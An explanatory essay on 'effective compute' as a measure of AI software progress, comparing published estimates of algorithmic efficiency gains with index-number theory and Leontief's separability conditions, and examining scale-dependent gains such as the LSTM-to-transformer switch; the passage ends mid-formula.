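# Summing AI software improvements into one number: effective compute, index numbers and the capital controversy

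## What effective compute is and how it is estimated

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by expressing better software as an equivalent amount of extra computing power. Developers make AI systems more capable by spending more computation on training them and by finding better methods, such as a new network design or a cleaner set of training texts. Methods lack the natural unit that computation has, so forecasters who want to add the two together convert methods into computation by estimating how much more computation an older method would have needed to do as well. The result is usually one figure, such as "software improves about 3× a year", which is used in forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability and in arguments about whether AI could speed up its own development.

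Economists have faced this kind of problem before. Index-number theory deals with how to summarise changes in many different prices or quantities in one figure. In the Cambridge capital controversy, which ran from the 1950s into the 1970s, economists argued over whether anyone can measure different kinds of machines as a single quantity of capital. AI researchers have borrowed individual tools from economics, but nobody appears to have published a full comparison of effective compute with either body of work.

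### Turning better methods into compute

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) this takes. For a given training method, performance generally improves with more compute, and the relation between the two is called the method's scaling curve.

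In an invented example, an old method scores 50 on a test when a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A new method reaches 50 with a quarter of the compute, 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) multiplier is 4, because the old method needs four times as much compute to reach the same score. If the developer now trains a model with the new method and the full 10²⁴ FLOP, the model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the CEG multiplier, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model should score 56, because the old method would score 56 with four times the compute.

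Effective compute is defined only relative to a reference algorithm, which here is the old method. The figure of 4 × 10²⁴ is an amount of old-method compute, and using a still older method as the reference would give a larger number for the same model. The example also assumes that the new scaling curve is the old one shifted sideways by the same factor everywhere. If the multiplier were 4 at one level of compute and 40 at another, the improvement would be scale-dependent, and describing it accurately would require the CEG function, which gives the multiplier at every level of compute.

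In a 2026 review of the evidence published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, its researcher Anson Ho defines effective compute in the same way, as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. Economists would recognise this as an aggregate, one number that stands in for several unlike quantities in a production function. A production function gives the most output obtainable from given inputs. Here the output is a model's capability, the inputs are compute and everything that makes up the training method, and effective compute replaces all of these inputs.

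*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the simplest version, C = A · T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the state of the software. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they infer it from the rise in capability that the rise in compute doesn't explain. Economists since Robert Solow have estimated total factor productivity in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The estimate of A also includes any error in measuring capability or compute, which matters a good deal when outsiders have to guess how much compute a company used.

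### What gets combined

Several different things go into A. The most visible is architecture, the design of the network. In language modelling, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, displaced older designs such as the LSTM (a network that reads text one step at a time). A second is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. A third is data, which covers how carefully developers filter and mix their texts and how much new text they generate with other models.

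Another improvement came from allocating compute better. A fixed compute budget can train a large network on less text or a smaller one on more, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a better balance than the one developers had been using. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put the compute saving from this change at 2× to 4× for the largest models of the day.

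Post-training covers what developers do to a model after the main training run (pre-training), such as teaching it to reason in steps before it answers. Inference is running the finished model. Software can reduce the compute needed for inference, and it can also let a model give better answers by computing for longer on each question. Estimates of the multiplier can include this second effect without anyone noticing. If a new model scores higher on a test because it computes for longer before answering, its training compute stays the same, so the gain looks like better training.

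Hardly any estimate covers the whole list. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together as "algorithmic progress". Ho thinks that name is probably a bit of a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes the definition even harder to apply. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites an early case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirty times, but it leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. Ho points out that distillation shifts the scaling curve to the left, but that a developer who has only trained models up to 10²⁵ FLOP can't use it to reach higher capabilities with the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

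### The first measurements

The current idea of effective compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. The usual measures of progress come in different units, and gains are hard to compare even within one unit. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of about five points. To avoid this problem, the paper holds performance constant and measures how much the training compute needed to reach it falls.

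Hernandez and Brown set the fixed level at the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. They trained a series of later networks from open-source code and measured the compute each one used to match AlexNet. To calculate it, they multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. Hardware efficiency improved 11-fold over the same period at the pace of Moore's law.

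EfficientNet achieved the factor of 44 because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass took half the operations. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took more than twice as many operations, so the overall gain was only 4.3×.

Because the data stayed the same and the optimiser settings hardly changed between networks, the result mostly reflects improvements in architecture, including the choice of a suitable network size. It excludes gains from better data or post-training. Hernandez and Brown measured inference separately and found an 18-fold efficiency gain in five years at AlexNet's level of performance.

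The measurement was sensitive to how the networks were trained. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for shrinking the step size during training, the measured gains often rose by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in the networks' final accuracy. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the factor would have been 30 instead of 44.

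Hernandez and Brown estimated growth in effective compute by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Between those years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance had improved 25-fold. They multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They presented this as the speculative part of their paper and suspected that 25 was too low, because a comparison that starts from AlexNet leaves out AlexNet's own efficiency gains over earlier methods, and because they had found a 61-fold gain in machine translation in three years.

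In its summary of the work, OpenAI wrote that compute in 2012 differs from compute in 2019 in the way that dollars from different years do, and needs a similar adjustment for inflation.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the single performance level with a statistical model. They let performance depend on compute raised to a power, multiplied by a software term that grows exponentially with the year. If a_year is the growth rate of the software term and a_compute is the power on compute, one year of progress is worth multiplying compute by exp(a_year / a_compute). They estimated that effective compute doubled about every nine months. They attributed part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to AlexNet's accuracy being a low bar, which tends to understate progress.

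### A statistical model for language

Ho and colleagues took this approach to language models in 2024. They assembled 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters N, the number of words or word fragments in the training data D, the publication date, and the loss L on standard texts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. The starting point was the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

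L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below. (A is a constant in this formula, not the state of software.) The second term is the error that comes from the network being finite in size, and the third the error that comes from the data being finite. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D by effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

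N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A network of a given size thus counts as larger in a later year, and a given quantity of text counts as more text. The statistical fit determines α′ and β′, the yearly growth rates of the two efficiencies. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute is roughly 6 · N_eff · D_eff, and the two growth rates add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

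The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or growth by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people round to 3. In the conference version of the same paper, Ho and colleagues changed the preferred model's estimate to 6.1 months. The median over all the variants they pooled was 7.5 months (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5), which is almost exactly 3× growth a year.

Doubling every 7.5 months means 14.4 doublings in the 108 months from 2014 to 2023, or a factor of about 22,000. So a given amount of compute with 2023 software could supposedly do as much as 22,000 times that amount with 2014 software. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, for a combined increase of about 22 billion-fold.

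Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and report that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. The nine-year total falls to about 7,400 with a doubling time of 8.4 months and rises above 200,000 with one of 6.1 months. All three doubling times come from the same project.

The model covers only pre-training. It can't separate better data from better use of data, because both increase D_eff. The doubling time also leaves out gains from a better split of the budget between N and D. N and D enter the formula separately, so a better split lowers the loss without raising either efficiency term. The model does allow an estimate for one large innovation, the transformer. In the first version of the paper, the transformer alone had a CEG multiplier of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at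 the average rate.

### Two ways to find the trend

Ho's review for Epoch sorts the methods into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". In the first method, a researcher picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less training compute over the years, and calculates the rate of progress from the slope. It requires no theory about how compute turns into capability. Hernandez and Brown used a similar method, with the advantage that they could train the networks themselves.

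The method does need many models at the same capability level with known training compute, and these are scarce. The slope is often fitted to only a handful of points, and one such fit implied progress of 30,000× a year. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month for a year would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million. Nobody believes that figure, and it is more likely that xAI simply trained its model less efficiently than OpenAI did.

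Ho and colleagues drew lines of this kind to check their 2024 model and found slower progress. The compute needed to match the performance of one language model, Megatron-LM, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match another, ALiBi, halved every 16.6 months. Both halving times fall inside the wide interval of the statistical estimate, but they correspond to efficiency gains of about 2× a year or less.

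The statistical method pools models of every level by assuming a formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, needed a yardstick that would last, because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are too hard for old models and too easy for new ones. They gave every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between them, and fitted all the numbers at once to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model's capability C then depends on its training compute F through

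C = k log(F) + b

where the logarithm is the natural one. The slope k is what a proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. Progress means that b rises over time while k stays put.

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, which makes it hard to separate the two contributions. Ho and colleagues first estimated k from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, each of which has four models of different sizes built to one recipe. Within a family b is constant, so any difference in capability comes from compute. The average estimate of k was 0.168. They then subtracted k log(F) from the capability of each leading model, excluding distilled models, to get its b, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's gain through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by exp(0.297/0.168), which is just under 6.

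This result also depends heavily on one input, k, because the formula divides by k inside an exponential. The LLaMA 2 family alone has k = 0.20, which implies 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has k = 0.12, which implies 20× a year. Ho and colleagues didn't know why the third family differed and were suspicious of it, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed the same k for all software because they lacked the data to test whether the gain varies with scale.

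### How far apart the estimates are

The review for Epoch AI includes two more estimates, both from 2025. Aaron Scher drew lines on graphs for a range of capability levels and found a median slope of 16× a year; after weighing other evidence, he settled on 20× overall. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a statistical model and estimated 3×.

Post-training is the large gap in all of these estimates, because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. The available figures are rough. Anthropic informally estimates a gain of 3× a year, without explaining why. Ho and a co-author estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks.

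Ho's own guess for all of training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though Ho warns that the guess might change from day to day. Ho also points out that at 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though their designs aren't very different. Better data and improvements whose gains grow with scale may each explain part of this.

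Informal tallies show a similar gap between measurement and judgement. In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland found that most estimates at a fixed level of performance fall between 2.5× and 3.5× a year, but his overall best guess was 6.3×.

Some of the agreement on 3× is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three sources with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. The first is Epoch's figure for training compute. The second is a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The third, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is the fall in the price of running models at a fixed benchmark score, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Training compute and running prices could fall at similar rates, but they don't have to, and Amodei's figure is only a guess.

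Work from the second half of 2026 has not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a working figure of one doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or a little over 6× a year, and adds that inference efficiency may be growing faster.

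The newest estimate is much lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier results into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from inference prices, which is 3.2× a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. The rest was split equally among the 2024 figure for language models, the nine-month doubling in computer vision, and an experimental estimate of the gains that don't depend on scale, which is only about 9% a year.

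The low result partly reflects a different definition of effective compute. In Tadepalli's model, it is the compute available for running AI researchers, multiplied by how much research each unit of compute yields. Training estimates make up half of the pool, but an increase in effective compute for training need not bring an equal increase in this measure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
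|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Scher, 2025, median slope | Mostly pre-training | 16× | – |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
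| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly inference | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) |

The interval in the first row is wider than the one in the original paper because it comes from a later calculation with updated data. The 80% intervals are personal judgements, while most of the others come from a statistical fit and don't include uncertainty about its assumptions, so their widths aren't strictly comparable.

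Estimates of overall progress depend considerably on which of these figures is used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* charts, updated in November 2026, show training compute for leading language models growing 5× a year. Effective compute therefore grows 15× a year if software improves 3× a year, and 50× if software improves 10×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a lower total of about 10× a year, which it obtains by multiplying the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, and which it describes as conservative.

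## When one multiplier can describe an improvement

Anyone who uses a figure such as "3× a year" assumes that better software is worth the same multiple of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues built that assumption into both of their statistical models. In the 1940s economists worked out the conditions under which one number can replace several different inputs. Experiments can test whether AI software meets those conditions. So far, many small improvements to language models seem to have a nearly fixed multiplier, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers, probably the largest improvement of all, doesn't seem to have one.

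### Leontief's condition

Suppose the owner of a bakery with large and small ovens wants a single figure for oven capacity. If a large oven can always replace three small ones without changing output, the owner can count it as three. But a large oven might replace three small ones when two bakers are working, and five when ten bakers are there to keep it full. The exchange rate between ovens then depends on the number of bakers, so no single figure for oven capacity is right for every shift.

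The economist Wassily Leontief turned this idea into a theorem. Let output be y = f(x₁, x₂, z), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs to be grouped and z is an input outside the group. Leontief (1947), in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*, proved that the function can take the form

y = F(J(x₁, x₂), z)

if and only if

∂/∂z [ (∂f/∂x₁) / (∂f/∂x₂) ] = 0

The fraction is the trade-off between the two grouped inputs, or how much extra x₂ makes up for losing a little x₁. The equation requires this trade-off to stay the same when z changes. It may still vary with x₁ and x₂, so the aggregate J needn't be a simple sum. With more inputs, the same must hold for every pair inside the group and every input outside it. Economists call this property separability, and Leontief developed the theory for them in a companion paper, *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure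 of Functional Relationships* (1947).

The conditions are stricter for a single capital figure covering a whole economy, because each firm has its own machines and production function. André Nataf showed in 1948 that if capital and labour can be distributed among firms in any way, their totals determine total output only if each firm's output is the sum of a part due to capital and a part due to labour. A machine would then have to add the same output with or without a worker to run it. In 1953 W. M. Gorman considered an economy that allocates inputs to firms efficiently. An aggregate then exists only if all firms, facing the same prices, add inputs in the same proportions as each other when they expand.

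Franklin Fisher studied the case in which workers can move between firms but machines can't. Fisher (1981), in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates*, restates the best-known result. If doubling all inputs doubles output, and each firm has one kind of capital, an aggregate capital stock exists only if every technical difference between firms is "capital augmenting". In symbols, firm v produces

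y = F(bᵥK, L)

where K is its capital, L its labour, F is the same function for every firm, and only the number bᵥ differs. One unit of a better machine then equals a fixed number of units of a worse one. The 2003 survey by Jesus Felipe and Fisher, *Aggregation in Production Functions*, covers all of these results and concludes that real economies are very unlikely to satisfy them.

Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, argued from the same theorems that because the existence of stable aggregates is in doubt, researchers should have data detailed enough to test the theorems' conditions before they rely on the totals.

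### The same condition for software

The economists proved these results for factories, and no published work appears to apply them to effective compute, but the translation is short. Let a model's performance P depend on a list of software choices s (architecture, optimiser, data and so on) and on training compute C. Leontief's condition determines whether one number A(s) can stand in for the whole list, so that

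P = G(A(s), C)

The trade-off between any two parts of the software must not depend on compute. Many software choices are either-or, which makes this trade-off awkward to express as a derivative. For those choices, the requirement is that if one software package beats another at some level of compute, it beats it at every level.

A stable ranking is still not enough for a multiplier. That takes the stronger form

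P = G(A(s) × C)

This is Fisher's capital-augmenting condition with compute in place of capital. Each operation under the new method counts as a fixed number of operations under the old one. Because log(A × C) = log A + log C, better software shifts the whole scaling curve sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic compute axis. G can be any increasing function, so P can be either the loss or a test score that depends only on the loss.

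We can still assign an effective compute to any single model whose performance the reference algorithm can reach. It is the amount of compute the reference algorithm would need to match that performance. But this amount may not equal the model's own compute times a multiplier that depends only on the software.

For language models the test comes down to comparing exponents. Suppose the old and new methods both follow power laws with the same loss floor E:

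L_old = E + a · C^(−p)

L_new = E + b · C^(−q)

The CEG function f(C) is the factor by which the new method can cut compute and still match an old-method run of size C. Setting the two losses equal gives

b · (C/f)^(−q) = a · C^(−p)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

The gain is the same at every scale only if p = q, in which case it equals (a/b)^(1/q). If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as runs get bigger. If it has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks until the new method is worse than the old one. A single multiplier would also fail if the new method had a lower floor, because no amount of compute would let the old method match a loss below its own floor.

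### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured these exponents directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained three families of small language models: a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer with four later changes undone, and a one-layer LSTM based on a strong recipe from just before transformers became dominant. They trained all three on the same web text, split into tokens (words or word fragments) in the same way, with 40 tokens per parameter.

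An unfair comparison is easy to produce by accident, because each design needs its own learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of eleven sizes, and fitted a trend to the best ones for each family. They then took the lowest loss that each family reached at each level of compute, from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted power laws:

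Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The exponents differ, so there is no single multiplier. Putting the numbers into the formula for f gives

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

which means that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP has a transformer equivalent that needs about 7 times less. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, still within the range of the experiments, the factor is about 14. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the size of a leading training run in 2023 on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, it is about 365.

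When the curves aren't parallel, "the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP" can mean two different numbers, which would be equal if the gain were a true multiplier. The factor of 365 is for an LSTM trained with that much compute, whose loss a transformer can match with only 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A transformer trained with the full 1.3 × 10²² FLOP reaches a much lower loss, and an LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, or 3,600 times as much. The usual definition of the CEG function gives the smaller factor, but calculating effective compute by multiplying a real model's training compute requires the larger one.

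The experiments were tiny by current standards. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP extends the fitted lines to runs with a hundred thousand times more compute. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale, and it probably won't happen.

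Tuning is a more serious worry than statistical noise. The 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but they don't show whether a better training recipe would have given the LSTM a steeper curve. Just switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. They did test a two-layer LSTM, which was worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

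Earlier evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also have a steeper curve than LSTMs when they model speech. Other studies found hardly any difference between architectures, but they measured a different exponent, the one for how loss falls with more data. The direction of the result seems fairly reliable to me, but only within the measured range, and the slope seems much less reliable beyond it.

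### Small changes that nearly keep the curves parallel

The older-style transformer, by contrast, has nearly the same exponent as the modern one. Its fitted curve is 74.9 · C^(−0.089), and the modern transformer's exponent is −0.093. The older version lacks four changes that developers adopted after 2017: a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), a different way of marking word order, an adjusted way to keep signals in a steady range, and a new learning-rate schedule. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these changes are scale-invariant, and they found the same for the choice of optimiser.

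They also measured most of the changes one at a time on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The newer activation function saved a factor of 1.17 in compute, the newer way of marking word order 1.44, and the learning-rate schedule less than 1.05. Moving from plain gradient descent to AdamW, the optimiser most developers use, saved a factor of 1.67. (Separate gains like these don't simply multiply, and the combined effect was smaller than their product.)

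Even these four changes are only approximately scale-invariant. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the formula gives a combined gain of about 1.1× at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 2× at 1.3 × 10²². Extending the curves a million-fold therefore roughly doubles the gain, even though the exponents differ by only 0.004, which is easy to dismiss on a graph. But an error of a factor of two over six orders of magnitude is tolerable for most forecasts, so quoting one multiplier for changes of this kind does little harm.

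### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Another improvement changed the balance between network size and training text rather than the network's design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Under their rule, ten times more compute meant a network about 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that network size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their work is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

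Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training anything. They took the Chinchilla loss formula as true, inserted the network sizes and text quantities that Kaplan's rule prescribes, and worked out how much compute a well-balanced run would need for the same loss. Under Kaplan's rule, the loss above the floor is

28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.076

where the first term comes from the limited size of the network and the second from the limited text. A well-balanced run follows a single power law with an exponent of about 0.154. In large runs Kaplan's rule starves the network of text, so the slowly falling second term dominates, and the gain from rebalancing grows roughly as the square root of compute.

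At small scales, the gain falls from about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where Kaplan's rule makes networks too small, to almost nothing near 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two recipes happen to agree. A researcher who tested the correction only near 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found it worthless. The table compares this correction's gain with the gain from replacing LSTMs, using values calculated from the formulas above.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM to modern transformer, LSTM compute fixed | LSTM to modern transformer, transformer compute fixed | Kaplan to Chinchilla |
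|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7× | 15× | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ | 26× | 91× | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ | 93× | 540× | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365× | 3,600× | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ | 1,200× | 19,000× | 18× |

The last column assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which they didn't. For GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule would have meant about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and rebalancing would have saved a factor of 11. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For those figures, the same loss formula gives a saving of about 3×, which agrees with the 2× to 4× that Ho and colleagues estimated for the largest models of the time.

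### How much of the progress depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues combined their measurements with estimates from other studies to account for progress up to 2023. The total is 3,360× in the revised version of their paper. Replacing LSTMs with transformers balanced by Kaplan's rule contributes 352×, and the Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7×. These two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300×, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for dividing up factors that multiply. The other changes they counted contribute about 2.6× combined.

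The 1,300× figure appears to be calculated with the transformer's compute held fixed. The published fits for the older-style transformer give about 1,400× on that basis, but only about 230× if the LSTM's compute is held fixed instead. Both definitions are reasonable, and their results differ by a factor of about six.

An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930× for the same period and 21,400× up to 2025. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which Forethought published in August 2026, still cites the larger figure and compares it with a gain of 155× for a developer whose compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Both figures predate the revision, but the contrast between them still holds. Most of the measured gain was available only to developers who kept building larger models, and part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is an old idea becoming more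 valuable as models grew.

The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on, could explain some of the gap, and so could many small improvements that they didn't test. The 22,000× figure may also be too high. The new total is too uncertain for us to choose between these explanations.

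To gauge that uncertainty, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction. They kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, so that only the extrapolation changed. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the curves move at 10¹⁶ FLOP as well, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but many of those curves do not fit the measurements, so the narrower range is more informative. The 25% is an assumption about how wrong the slopes might be, and neither range is a confidence interval. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. The finding that progress depended on scale is therefore much firmer than any particular estimate of how much progress there was.

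### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

The decomposition includes one large gain, from mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, that Gundlach and colleagues treated as constant without measuring it. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every parameter helps process every token. An MoE model replaces part of each layer with many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues used a handful of earlier comparisons to estimate the gain at 2× or less, and they left its dependence on scale to future work.

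Other researchers have found larger gains that grow with compute. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models and varied the size of the experts, which most developers had kept fixed. Their fitted curves imply that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The factor grows by only about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, measured the same way, grows by about 140%. These results therefore differ from the 2× figure mainly in the size of the gain, and much less in how fast it grows with compute.

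In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) define "efficiency leverage", which is the CEG multiplier under another name. They trained over 300 models and found that it rises with compute for every MoE design they tested. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP, which they checked by training a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens using over seven times the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one scale, but a single pair of models isn't enough to confirm how the gain grows with compute.

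Clark and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in 2022 that MoE models lose their advantage over dense models once models become large enough. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. MoE models need longer training to do well, so a fixed amount of text limits the larger ones. When MoE and dense models each get the best amount of text for their compute, the advantage widens as models grow. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also reports an advantage that increases with model size and the number of experts.

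If this explanation is right, the two sides measured different things, and their disagreement is a case of Leontief's problem. The exchange rate between MoE software and compute depends on a further input, the supply of text. It also depends on memory. The MoE model that Tian and colleagues trained has almost three times as many parameters to store as the dense model it was compared with, so a developer with plenty of processors and little memory would value the method at less than the factor of seven.

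Theory hasn't settled whether the gain must grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged. Under those conditions, a fixed multiplier would be roughly right. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out that most experiments keep the rest of the network's design fixed. They may therefore miss gains from redesigning the whole model around its experts.

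Forethought takes the larger MoE estimates as a sign that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. Replacing 2× with 7× in their calculation would raise their total for 2023 from 3,360× to about 12,000×. But Gundlach and colleagues exclude the better MoE recipes because most of them came after 2023. Forethought's objection applies more strongly to progress since then.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

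Scale can also work against an improvement. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Transformers can still be ranked above LSTMs, even though no fixed multiplier describes the gain, because they do better throughout the measured range. Filtered and unfiltered data don't even have a fixed ranking, since the better choice depends on scale, so no single number for software quality can include filtering.

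All of these experiments concern pre-training, and almost all measure performance by loss. No one has published a comparable curve for the training that teaches models to reason. Forethought suspects that the benefits of this training grow strongly with scale, because it rewards correct answers and a weak model produces too few of them to learn from. This would be difficult to test, since reasoning training follows a long series of other steps, each of which can change the result.

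## Whether separate gains can be multiplied together

Estimates of total software progress often start from a list of separate improvements. If one change halves the compute needed for a given level of performance and another cuts it to a third, people usually assume that together they cut it to a sixth. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so forecasters often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this in 2024 as "counting the OOMs". In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected about two OOMs from better algorithms and two or three from more compute in the four years after GPT-4. He added them to predict that effective compute would grow about 100,000-fold.

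To state the assumption exactly, let G(a) be the CEG multiplier of improvement a relative to the reference algorithm, at a fixed level of performance. For two improvements a and b,

log G(a and b) = log G(a) + log G(b) + I

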